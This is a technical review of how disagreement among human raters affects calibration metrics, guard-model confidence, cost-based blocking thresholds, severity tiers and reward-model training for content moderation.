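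ECE has a deeper problem when people disagree, because "correct" then usually means "same as the majority label". *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explains this with an imaginary classifier whose scores exactly match how people vote on every item. Suppose 60% of people find each of ten comments harmful. The classifier gives all ten a score of 0.6, and the majority label is "harmful" all ten times. Its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 60%, so its ECE is 0.40, even though every score matches the share of people who find the comment harmful. To keep its accuracy and bring its ECE down to zero, it would have to give every comment a score of 1.0, although 40% of people don't find them harmful.

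Baan and colleagues measured this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The all-knowing classifier had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained on majority labels, had a better ECE of 0.14.

"Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree" proposes comparing a classifier's probabilities directly with people's votes on each item. Its main measure, DistCE, is the total variation distance between the two. With two labels, this is the difference between the score and the vote share, so a score of 0.9 for a comment that 60% of people find harmful has an error of 0.3. A second measure compares how uncertain the classifier is with how divided the voters are, and a third checks whether both rank the possible labels in the same order. A classifier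 whose probabilities always match the vote shares gets a perfect result on all three.

The appropriate measure depends on what the score is for. ECE against majority labels suits a platform that enforces a written rule and treats the majority of trained raters as the authority, because the score should then estimate how likely that majority is to say "harmful". If a platform wants to know how many of its users would object, it needs a measure based on vote shares.

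Distribution-based measures need many more ratings. If 60% of all raters see harm in a comment, the share who see harm in a panel of three can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A classifier that correctly outputs 0.6 would still have an average DistCE of 0.23 because the panel is so small. With 100 raters, the average falls to about 0.04. A DistCE from a typical safety dataset means little unless the researchers also estimate how much of it comes from sampling.

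### How much calibration repairs

The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained classifier's log-odds by the same number, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75, which exactly undoes the stretch in the example from Cheng, Asi and Duchi. Temperature scaling never changes which label scores higher, so accuracy stays the same.

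In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested how much such repairs can achieve. They used Instagram comments that five crowd workers each rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. The main experiments cover 9,553 comments that at least three raters considered cyberbullying and that had a single most-voted severity level. All five raters chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments.

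The best five of the eleven classifiers had similar macro-F1 scores against the majority label, between 0.68 and 0.70. Two of those five differed only in their training labels, which were majority votes for one and vote shares for the other. Their F1 scores were 0.685 and 0.696, respectively, but their Brier scores, which here measure the squared distance between predicted and actual vote shares, were 0.294 and 0.155.

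The researchers then repaired the majority-trained classifier step by step. Even a perfect classifier would have a Brier score of about 0.069, because five votes are only a sample, so they reported what percentage of the gap between 0.294 and 0.069 each step closed.

| Step | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible adjustment, fitted to majority votes | 0.164 | 58% |
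| The same kind of adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

This result qualifies the HateXplain study's pessimistic conclusion, because a later fix can recover much of the match with vote shares even though it barely changes accuracy. The result also fits the calculation for small panels, since a majority vote of five raters pushes scores toward the extremes much less than a majority vote of a hundred.

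The adjustment fitted to vote shares also needs only one rating per comment. Its Brier score was 0.146 with one rating, the same as with all five, because it estimates only 12 numbers from the whole dataset. A company with a working classifier could collect one rating each for a few thousand comments and use them to correct the classifier's scores.

Much of the benefit of soft labels also seems to come from making classifiers less confident in general. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticizes studies of soft labels for rarely comparing them with label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability off every hard label and requires no extra annotation. Bisharat and colleagues made that comparison and found that, after the same adjustment, a classifier trained with label smoothing had a Brier score of 0.143, against 0.137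 for one trained on real votes.

Baan and colleagues' results agree quite closely with those from the Instagram data, although they seem less impressed by temperature scaling. It cut their classifier's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22, a change they describe as very small. That is a reduction in DistCE of about 15%, compared with 17% in the Instagram data. The Brier score squares each error, so it gives much more credit for removing the largest ones. Baan and colleagues also found that temperature scaling worsened some scores that had matched the votes almost perfectly. Samples of 20 people's votes came much closer to the full set of 100 than the classifier did, with or without scaling.

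Calibration also doesn't reveal which comments people disagree about. Bisharat and colleagues used the classifier's uncertainty to pick out disputed comments and got an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Adjusting the scores didn't help. Calibration brings the classifier closer to people on average by making it less certain overall.

Three more results limit what the study shows:

- **Other datasets.** On ConvAbuse, a set of abusive messages to chatbots, temperature scaling closed 27% of the gap and all the steps together closed only 32%. On a dataset about irony, the figures were 63% and 67%.
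- **Severe comments.** For the 487 comments with a majority label of "severe", training on vote shares brought no benefit after adjustment. The majority-trained classifier was slightly better in six of ten test rounds.
- **Groups of raters.** In the irony data, training on vote shares improved the match with both men's and women's votes, but the match with women's votes stayed worse by the same amount. A single score per text can't follow two groups that disagree about it.

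The experiment also leaves out the disagreement that matters most for a binary label, which is whether a comment is cyberbullying at all. Bisharat and colleagues dropped all "not cyberbullying" votes before computing the shares. A comment with three votes for "mild" and two for "not cyberbullying" therefore has a target of 100% mild, and a classifier trained to match that target learns nothing about the two dropped votes.

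### Abstaining and weighting raters

Another way to use disagreement is to let the classifier abstain and send uncertain cases to a person. In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) first checked whether soft labels alone would make a classifier less confident about disputed posts. They combined HateXplain with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and reduced both to a yes/no label. Soft labels gave slightly better calibration and similar F1 scores, but the classifier was still highly confident about many disputed posts.

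The classifier trained on soft labels also did worse when it was allowed to abstain. When the researchers required 95% accuracy on the posts it decided, it could decide only 32% of all posts, compared with 48% for a classifier trained on hard labels. This may be partly because accuracy again meant agreement with the majority label, and partly because the soft labels were not plain vote shares. The researchers passed the vote counts through a formula that turns a 2–1 vote into 0.73 and a 3–0 vote into 0.95, so even unanimous posts had labels that expressed some uncertainty.

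Crowd-Calibrator adds an estimate of how a crowd would judge each post. It trains a small model for each of 24 people who had labeled more than 2,000 posts in other hate speech datasets, then combines the models' predictions. If the main classifier's probabilities are far from this simulated crowd's, the system abstains. Most versions also abstain when the classifier's confidence is low, because otherwise the system could label a post on which the classifier and the simulated crowd are equally uncertain.

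On test posts from the same datasets as the training data, this was no better than abstaining when confidence was low. Averaged over all levels of abstention, accuracy was 92.9% with the simulated crowd and 93.0% without it. On three other hate speech datasets it did better, with gains of about 2 percentage points on two of them and 16 on HateCheck, a set of short test cases. These gains are probably overstated, because Khurana and colleagues reported results for the group of simulated raters that worked best on each dataset, while a company would have to choose the group before knowing the answers.

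*Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each item has one correct label and learns how much to rely on each annotator. For each text, a second model assigns a weight to each annotator, and the weighted votes become the soft label. Training adjusts these weights so that the classifier does well on 1,000 items with verified labels, especially on the combination of topic and label where it performs worst.

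The method was tested on chatbot answers from a security company, each labelled by three people and three language models. In one example, a chatbot explains that people can reach the dark web through the Tor network, then warns about the risks. The three people labelled this answer toxic, the three models labelled it non-toxic, and the verified label was toxic. A plain vote share gives the answer 0.5, while learned weights can give the human labels more influence.

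| Data | Majority vote | Plain vote shares | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, average accuracy | 79.2% | 85.5% | 89.8% |
| Chatbot answers, worst group | 59.6% | 62.6% | 77.8% |
| HateXplain, average accuracy | 71.4% | 74.3% | 79.2% |
| HateXplain, worst group | 65.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |

Cheng, Wu and colleagues found that plain vote shares beat majority votes by three points on HateXplain, whereas Muhumuza and colleagues found no difference. The experiments aren't equivalent, because Cheng, Wu and colleagues merged "hateful" and "offensive" and added labels from three language models to the three human ones. They still used the majority vote of the three humans as the correct answer, so a vote among all six annotators could differ from it. Learned weights had a further advantage because the method could learn from the verified items to favour the three humans.

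The method is useful when annotators vary in quality and the team has a trustworthy reference, such as expert verdicts under a clear policy. It doesn't preserve disagreement, because it gives little weight to annotators who consistently differ from the reference, whatever their reasons.

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports a smaller result that is consistent with the rest. It compared BERT classifiers for emotions in text and found that hard labels gave the highest F1, while soft labels gave probabilities closer to the raters' votes. Apart from the gains that Cheng, Wu and colleagues report, these studies suggest that soft labels will improve a classifier's scores much more than its yes/no verdicts.

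### How well calibrated guard models are

A guard model is a classifier that screens an AI system's prompts or answers for harm. Many are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers calculate a model's confidence from the relative probabilities it assigns to the two words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine such models on 12 public datasets.

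WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for answers, at 11.4%. ECE also varied greatly between datasets. The first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench. Most of the models that the researchers examined closely gave the majority of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

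ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. On prompts designed to get around safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. With that F1 score, at most 13% of its classifications were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 of the 35 percentage points of ECE. If both figures are correct, WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these prompts, and lowering all its confidence scores would have made its calibration worse.

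Temperature scaling helped only a little when Liu and colleagues set the temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others. It lowered Llama Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% but raised MD-Judge's on answers from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another method uses a blank input to measure a model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", then corrects for it. This improved most models on prompts but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%, and it made several models worse on answers. Temperature scaling helped much more in the Instagram study, probably because the researchers could fit the temperature to data of the same kind as the test comments.

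Part of the miscalibration may come from guard models relying on the user's prompt when they classify the chatbot's answer. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot answers with a single space and used three versions of Llama Guard to classify them as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the prompt was harmless and 16% when it was harmful.

All these figures treat a single label per item as correct, so the objection from Baan and colleagues applies. Accounting for it makes overconfident guard models look worse. Suppose a model is 95% confident and matches the majority label 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points. If the majority on each item consists of 80% of people, then on average only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of people agree with the model's verdict, and the gap measured against people's judgments is 27 points.

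Accurate guard models can have unreliable confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard were among the best classifiers tested, but their confidence scores were less reliable than those of the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE at 8.75%. It also reports how often each model was wrong with over 90% confidence, which is useful for safety work because a system that sends only uncertain cases to a person will never send these errors.

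Some newer guards have much lower calibration errors. *SafeLens* (2026), a video guard, has an ECE of 5.4% in its fast first stage. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard for images and text with an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. These results show that guards can be well calibrated against single labels, but they don't establish a trend, because each comes from a different test and SafeLens used its own validation data.

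The last of these studies also compared its guard with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, so a company can change almost nothing by moving the score threshold for blocking. With at most 1% of harmless items blocked, it kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful items it catches).

A decision threshold is also useful only if it keeps its meaning when the content changes. *UniGuard* (2026) trains its guard with an extra penalty for badly calibrated confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on development data. The guard decided cases above it, and the rest went to a person or a stronger model. With the same threshold, the guard still decided a larger share of cases than the comparison guards in new settings, such as AI agents and user-supplied policies.

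## Choosing where the line between safe and harmful goes

The right threshold for blocking an AI answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so a calibrated score isn't enough to decide what to block. If an answer has a 30% chance of being harmful, it is probably harmless, but showing it may still be a worse choice than blocking it if the harm would be serious.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, C_miss the cost of showing a harmful item and C_false the cost of blocking a harmless one. If correct decisions cost nothing, showing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Blocking is cheaper when

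p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Blocking ten items that each have a 0.1 probability of being harmful causes about nine false alarms, which together are as bad as the one miss it prevents. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9.

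In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a general version of this rule and showed that a two-way decision depends on the penalties assigned to its outcomes only through this threshold. A company therefore has to decide how many harmless answers it would block to stop one harmful one, but it doesn't have to put a price on harm.

Many teams choose how to weigh misses against false alarms without noticing that they have. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that ranking classifiers by accuracy assumes both mistakes are equally bad. They had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and more than half of the papers at two of them used accuracy. For teams that can't agree on how much worse one mistake is than the other, they propose averaging the expected loss over a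 plausible range of thresholds. A range from 0.05 to 0.20, for example, covers cases where a miss is 4 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

Meta publicly moved its line in January 2025. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Under the cost rule, a higher threshold means Meta now gives wrongful removals more weight relative to misses. Zuckerberg also said that the filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations and that Meta would wait for user reports about the rest, which also raises the severity cut. Meta can change these settings without retraining its models because, according to its page *how enforcement technology works*, one system predicts whether a post breaks a rule and another decides whether to delete it, demote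 it or send it to a reviewer.

### Why a share of raters is not a probability of harm

What the raters were asked to do determines whether the share of them who call an item harmful can replace p in the decision rule. If it does replace p, a threshold of 0.1 means that one vote in five is enough to block the item.

If they apply a written rule, the item either breaks the rule or doesn't, and their votes are evidence about which. Take a rule that 8% of items break, and raters who each flag 80% of the items that break it and 10% of the others. If the raters make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

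| "Harmful" votes out of five | Share of raters | Probability that the item breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 0.2% |
| Two | 40% | 6% |
| Three | 60% | 69% |
| Four | 80% | 99% |

Even when missing a violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an item should need three votes from these raters to be labeled harmful, because an item with two votes has only a 6% chance of breaking the rule. A majority vote is the right threshold here, but better raters or a more common violation would change that.

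If raters give their own opinions, the share who call an item harmful estimates how many readers will find it harmful. This share can stand in for p if the harm falls on those readers and blocking the item is a loss to every other reader. A threshold of 0.1 then means blocking any item that more than a tenth of readers find harmful. This reasoning fails for bomb-making instructions, because the people they harm may never read them.

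People may consider a comment harmful and still not want it blocked. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that participants wanted to avoid only 37% of the comments they had rated at least slightly toxic. Three in ten participants thought none of the comments they rated should be removed from a platform, including some who had rated a comment extremely toxic.

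### Severe harms and lower agreement thresholds

Some misses do more harm than others, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each item can have its own threshold. Elkan's example is a bank checking card payments. The bank gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent payment and loses $20 when it refuses a legitimate one. When it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the payment is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%.

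The same reasoning can justify a lower agreement threshold for severe harms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold falls to 1%, and two votes from the five raters in the table above are enough. But severe harms are usually rarer. If only 1% of items break the rule, two votes imply a 0.7% chance of a violation, which is below the threshold, so the team needs three votes again. Severity therefore justifies a lower agreement threshold only if it makes a miss worse by more than enough to offset the harm's rarity.

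A team with graded ratings can assign a penalty to each rating and average the penalties for each item. Suppose a rating of 0 or 1 has a penalty of 0, a 2 has a penalty of 1, a 3 has a penalty of 5 and a 4 has a penalty of 25. Item A from the first section, with six 0s and four 4s, then averages 10, and item B, with four 1s and six 2s, averages 0.6. If blocking an item has a penalty of 2, the team should block A and show B, which is the opposite of what a majority vote with a severity cut at 2 would do. These penalties are invented, but a team that uses a majority vote also weighs mild harm against grave harm, without stating the weights.

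### Sending the middle to human reviewers

A company can also set two thresholds, blocking items above the upper one, showing items below the lower one and having people review the rest. The costs determine both thresholds. Suppose a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and a review costs 0.3, and reviewers always decide correctly. If an item has probability p of being harmful, showing it has an expected cost of 9p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Both exceed the cost of a review when p is between about 0.03 and 0.7, so those items should go to a reviewer. If a review costs 0.6, the range shrinks to about 0.07 to 0.4, and at 0.9 the two thresholds merge into the single threshold of 0.1.

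Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, say that fixed thresholds for removal and review are typical in practice but argue that they can be inefficient. Reviewer capacity and the number of incoming posts change over time. If 10,000 posts a day fall between the two thresholds and reviewers can handle 6,000, the queue grows by 4,000 a day until the company moves the thresholds closer together.

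Fixed thresholds also limit what the classifier can learn. Reviewers label only posts that score above the threshold, so if the classifier gives a new kind of harmful post a low score, nobody corrects the error. Sending reviewers a small random sample of low-scoring posts would help.

Delay also does harm if a post stays visible while it waits for review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats this harm as proportional to the views the post collects before review. Nobody knows at first which posts will spread, and the study finds that standard rules, which rank posts by their current or expected remaining harm, can fall well short of the best order. A review band therefore works best for content that a company can hold back until someone has checked it. Human review is rarely practical for a chatbot answer that a user is waiting for.

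### Thresholds for individual users

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) measured how poorly a single cutoff between safe and harmful suits different people. Its 17,280 participants in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. Of the comments that the Perspective API scored at 0.9 or above, only about half had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse.

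The researchers then tested whether setting Perspective's threshold separately for each person would improve accuracy, counting a decision as correct if it matched whether that person wanted to see the comment. The best single threshold for everyone had an accuracy of 0.37. Personal thresholds raised the average to 0.68, which the researchers describe as an 86% improvement.

That comparison is too favourable to personal thresholds. The researchers apparently chose each person's threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 20 comments, so some of the gain probably comes from overfitting. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which blocks everything.

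The baseline was also very weak, because the researchers chose the common threshold to maximise F1 (which combines precision and recall) rather than accuracy. At 0.18, the lowest threshold with the maximum F1, Perspective would have flagged about 91% of the sample. Combined with the reported precision of 0.35, this implies that blocking nothing would have been right about 64% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds. Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped even less, with a best accuracy of 0.44 for age groups. The study supports the claim that people want different lines better than it supports the claim that moving Perspective's threshold gives them what they want.

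A personal threshold also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks comments, so it can't help someone who would rank them differently. Later work with the same data, including work by Fleisig and colleagues, predicted each person's ratings instead. The guard models described below let a company choose the line, rather than each user. The law also limits how far a platform can leave that choice to its users.

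### Severity tiers in BingoGuard

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model from Salesforce that gives each AI answer a severity level from 0 (safe) to 4, with the levels defined separately for 11 topics. For privacy invasion, an answer that only discusses the subject is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on directly are level 4. A children's app could block everything from level 1 upwards, while a tool for security researchers might start blocking at level 3.

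People can apply these definitions fairly consistently. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated to account for how far apart the levels are, was 0.67 on 200 answers with at least three annotators each. On a test set of 988 answers, BingoGuard predicted the levels with a macro-averaged F1 of 78.4%, compared with 54.3% for GPT-4o given five examples.

The test set also shows where guard models with a yes/no output separate safe answers from harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers each model detected.

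| Guard model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| BingoGuard, yes/no output | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

All three models treat most level 1 answers as safe. BingoGuard does so because Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of its yes/no training. Including them lowered scores on other benchmarks, perhaps because those benchmarks count such answers as safe. So although BingoGuard has five severity levels, its yes/no output still uses a line that suits other researchers' benchmarks.

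A guard model's confidence is a poor measure of how severe a harm is, so moving the decision threshold can't replace severity levels. Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard both gave harmful answers at every severity level an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9. BingoGuard's probabilities ranked the answers in the wrong order for 80 of the 279 test prompts that had several answers of different severity. Severity training also didn't improve yes/no detection much. Without it, BingoGuard's detection rate on its own test set fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and its average F1 on public benchmarks rose by 0.4.

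### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" class

Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on the application. A company using the model can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The "controversial" label records disagreement between models rather than between people. The developers split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, making one stricter than the other by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labeled the half it wasn't trained on. An item got the pair's shared label if the two models agreed and "controversial" if they disagreed. The developers later used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels. The report is inconsistent about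 which proportions produced the stricter model.

None of these steps involves counting human votes. An item that divides people evenly will be labeled "safe" if both models classify it as safe, and an item that people agree about can become "controversial" because one model misclassified it. The "controversial" class contains texts near the boundary these models learned, which may not be the texts that people disagree about.

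The two modes are still useful for showing where other people's test sets draw the line. These are F1 scores for the largest version, with 8 billion parameters, on English prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode | Better mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
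| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

Switching the same model from strict to loose mode, which changes only the treatment of "controversial" prompts, lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis and raises it by more than 12 on OpenAI Moderation. Evidently, the people who labeled Aegis marked many borderline prompts as unsafe, while those who labeled OpenAI Moderation marked many as safe. A guard model's score on either set therefore partly measures whether it draws the line where the labelers did. WildGuard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis (89.4 against 71.5) but lower on OpenAI Moderation (72.1 against 79.5), so a company choosing between them could pick a different model depending on which test set it used.

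Qwen3Guard's average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test set. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competitor with only one setting. The higher figure shows how well Qwen3Guard can do when its user already knows which mode fits the data, but it isn't a fair comparison with models that have only one mode. For AI answers, the choice hardly matters. Strict mode alone averages 83.6, choosing the better mode for each test set gives 83.9, and the best competitor averages 79.9.

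The Qwen Team also found that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label answers. The team suggests that some labelers mark borderline prompts as safe because they assume the AI system will answer them safely, while others mark them as harmful to stop them early.

### Continuous thresholds

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, object that a "controversial" class forces a company to accept the whole class, reject it all, or pay people to review it. Their OpenGuardrails model blocks an item if the probability of "unsafe" as the first word of its verdict reaches a threshold. A company can set the threshold and choose which kinds of harm to look for separately for each request. The suggested thresholds are 0.3 ("low"), 0.5 ("medium") and 0.7 ("high"), so "low" blocks the most.

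Some of the criticism of Qwen3Guard in the OpenGuardrails paper is mistaken. The paper describes Qwen3Guard's "controversial" labels as human-validated, which doesn't match how Qwen3Guard's developers made them. It also argues that nobody can set a continuous threshold on Qwen3Guard because the model writes its verdict as text, but another research team has since done so. On six English prompt sets, OpenGuardrails averages an F1 of 87.1, compared with 84.3 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Qwen3Guard would average 88.3, ahead of OpenGuardrails, if its better mode were used on each set.

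A continuous threshold offers finer control than two modes, but it only sets how confident the model must be to label something harmful. The BingoGuard results suggest that, after training on hard labels, this confidence may not separate mild harm from grave harm.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of line matters. They built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 AI answers, each assigned one of five severity tiers. The strict line counts only the lowest tier as safe, the moderate line the lowest two, and the loose line the lowest three. They used separate validation data to choose a new threshold for each guard model and each line. The table shows F1 on prompts, and its first row is calculated from the proportions of the tiers.

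| Guard model | Strict line | Moderate line | Loose line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every prompt | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The scores fall partly because F1 tends to drop when harmful items are rarer, as the first row shows, and only a quarter of the prompts are harmful under the loose line, compared with half under the strict one. Ding and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that existing guard models perform poorly when the line moves. Rarity can't explain why, on AI answers, Qwen3Guard did worst under the strict line (69.2, against 79.5 under the loose one). Llama Guard 3 scored 66.7 under the strict line on both prompts and answers, no better than flagging everything.

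Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard, a model that gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. They had a language model score the training items using written definitions of severity, then rescaled the scores so that items originally labeled "safe" fell between 0 and 40 and the others between 40 and 100. The full method had an average F1 of 81.8 on prompts across the three lines, compared with 64.3 when they trained on the yes/no labels alone. Turning the yes/no labels into random scores on either side of the middle gave only 64.6, so a continuous output doesn't help unless the training data contain information about severity.

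The comparison favours FlexGuard because its training scores and the benchmark's tiers use the same definitions of severity. On older prompt test sets with their original yes/no labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0, level with Qwen3Guard in loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4. A company that needs only one line, and whose line matches an existing model's, would gain little by switching to FlexGuard.

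FlexGuard is more useful for a company that expects to change where it draws the line. Thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, taken directly from the written definitions without any validation data, gave F1 scores of 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6 on prompts. But if the company disagrees with those definitions about which harms are worse, no threshold will correct the ranking, and it will have to collect its own severity ratings.

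## Preference data and reward models built from harm judgments

A guard model blocks a harmful answer after a chatbot has written it. Developers also use harm judgments to train the chatbot to write fewer such answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A reward model learns from these preference pairs to score any answer, and further training steers the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. A developer could use a guard model's verdict as the score instead, but the chatbot would then learn the guard's distinction between safe and harmful answers.

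### From harm scores to preference pairs

If raters have scored answers one at a time, a team can build preference pairs from the scores. Suppose four answers to a prompt have mean severities of 0.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. They form six pairs, and in each pair the answer with the lower score is better. If the team first converts the scores to binary labels with a cutoff of 2, only three pairs still have a better and a worse answer.

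| Pair | Difference in severity | After a cut at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 1.6 | 1.2 | Tie |
| 0.4 and 1.9 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 1.6 and 1.9 | 0.3 | Tie |
| 0.4 and 3.8 | 3.4 | First is better |
| 1.6 and 3.8 | 2.2 | First is better |
| 1.9 and 3.8 | 1.9 | First is better |

The same answer loses all three remaining pairs, so the reward model learns to avoid it but nothing about the order of the other three answers. A cut at 1.8 leaves four pairs, including the one that differs by only 0.3, while the answers at 0.4 and 1.6 still get the same label.

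If m of the k answers to a prompt are harmful, the prompt gives m(k − m) usable pairs, which is zero when all the answers are on the same side of the cut. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers 5% of the time and a team samples four answers per prompt. If the answers are independent, about 81% of prompts produce no pairs, and the team loses any information about mild harm it could have gotten from those prompts.

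Ties also occur when raters compare answers directly. If seven of ten raters see no difference between two answers and three prefer the first, dropping the ties leaves a 3–0 vote. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives the first answer 65% of the vote. A majority vote records either result only as a win for the first answer.

One clear advantage of comparisons over separate labels is that a rater's general strictness cancels out. The strict and lenient raters described earlier, whose labels differed although their rankings matched, would agree about every pair. The drawback is that a preference pair doesn't show whether either answer is harmful, since both could be death threats or both could be recipes.

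Majority votes on pairs can also contradict each other. Suppose one rater ranks three answers X, Y, Z from least to most harmful, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because X would have to score higher than itself. If three raters ranked three answers at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18, but cycles should be rarer with real raters because they agree more often. Mean ratings can't form a cycle, since numbers always have an order.

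### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each answer a reward r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A's reward is 2 higher, the chance is 88%. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier, with the pair's label as the target.

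Suppose ten raters split 6–4 in favour of A. If the team keeps the split as a soft label of 0.6, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the team stores only "A is better", a larger gap always lowers the loss.

| Reward gap | Implied share preferring A | Loss with hard label | Loss with soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
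| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2.01 |

In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and similar pairs may have opposite labels, but it still tends to be too large. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained the same kind of reward model on both types of label and found smaller gaps with soft labels. As with classifiers, entering each rater's vote as a separate training example has the same effect as using soft labels.

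The size of the gap matters because the next stage of training can magnify it. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If A and B were equally likely before and β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 makes A 58 times as likely as B, even though 40% of raters preferred B. A gap of 2 would make A almost 500 million times as likely. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe this loss of minority answers as preference collapse. Soft labels reduce the loss, but preventing it would require a much larger β.

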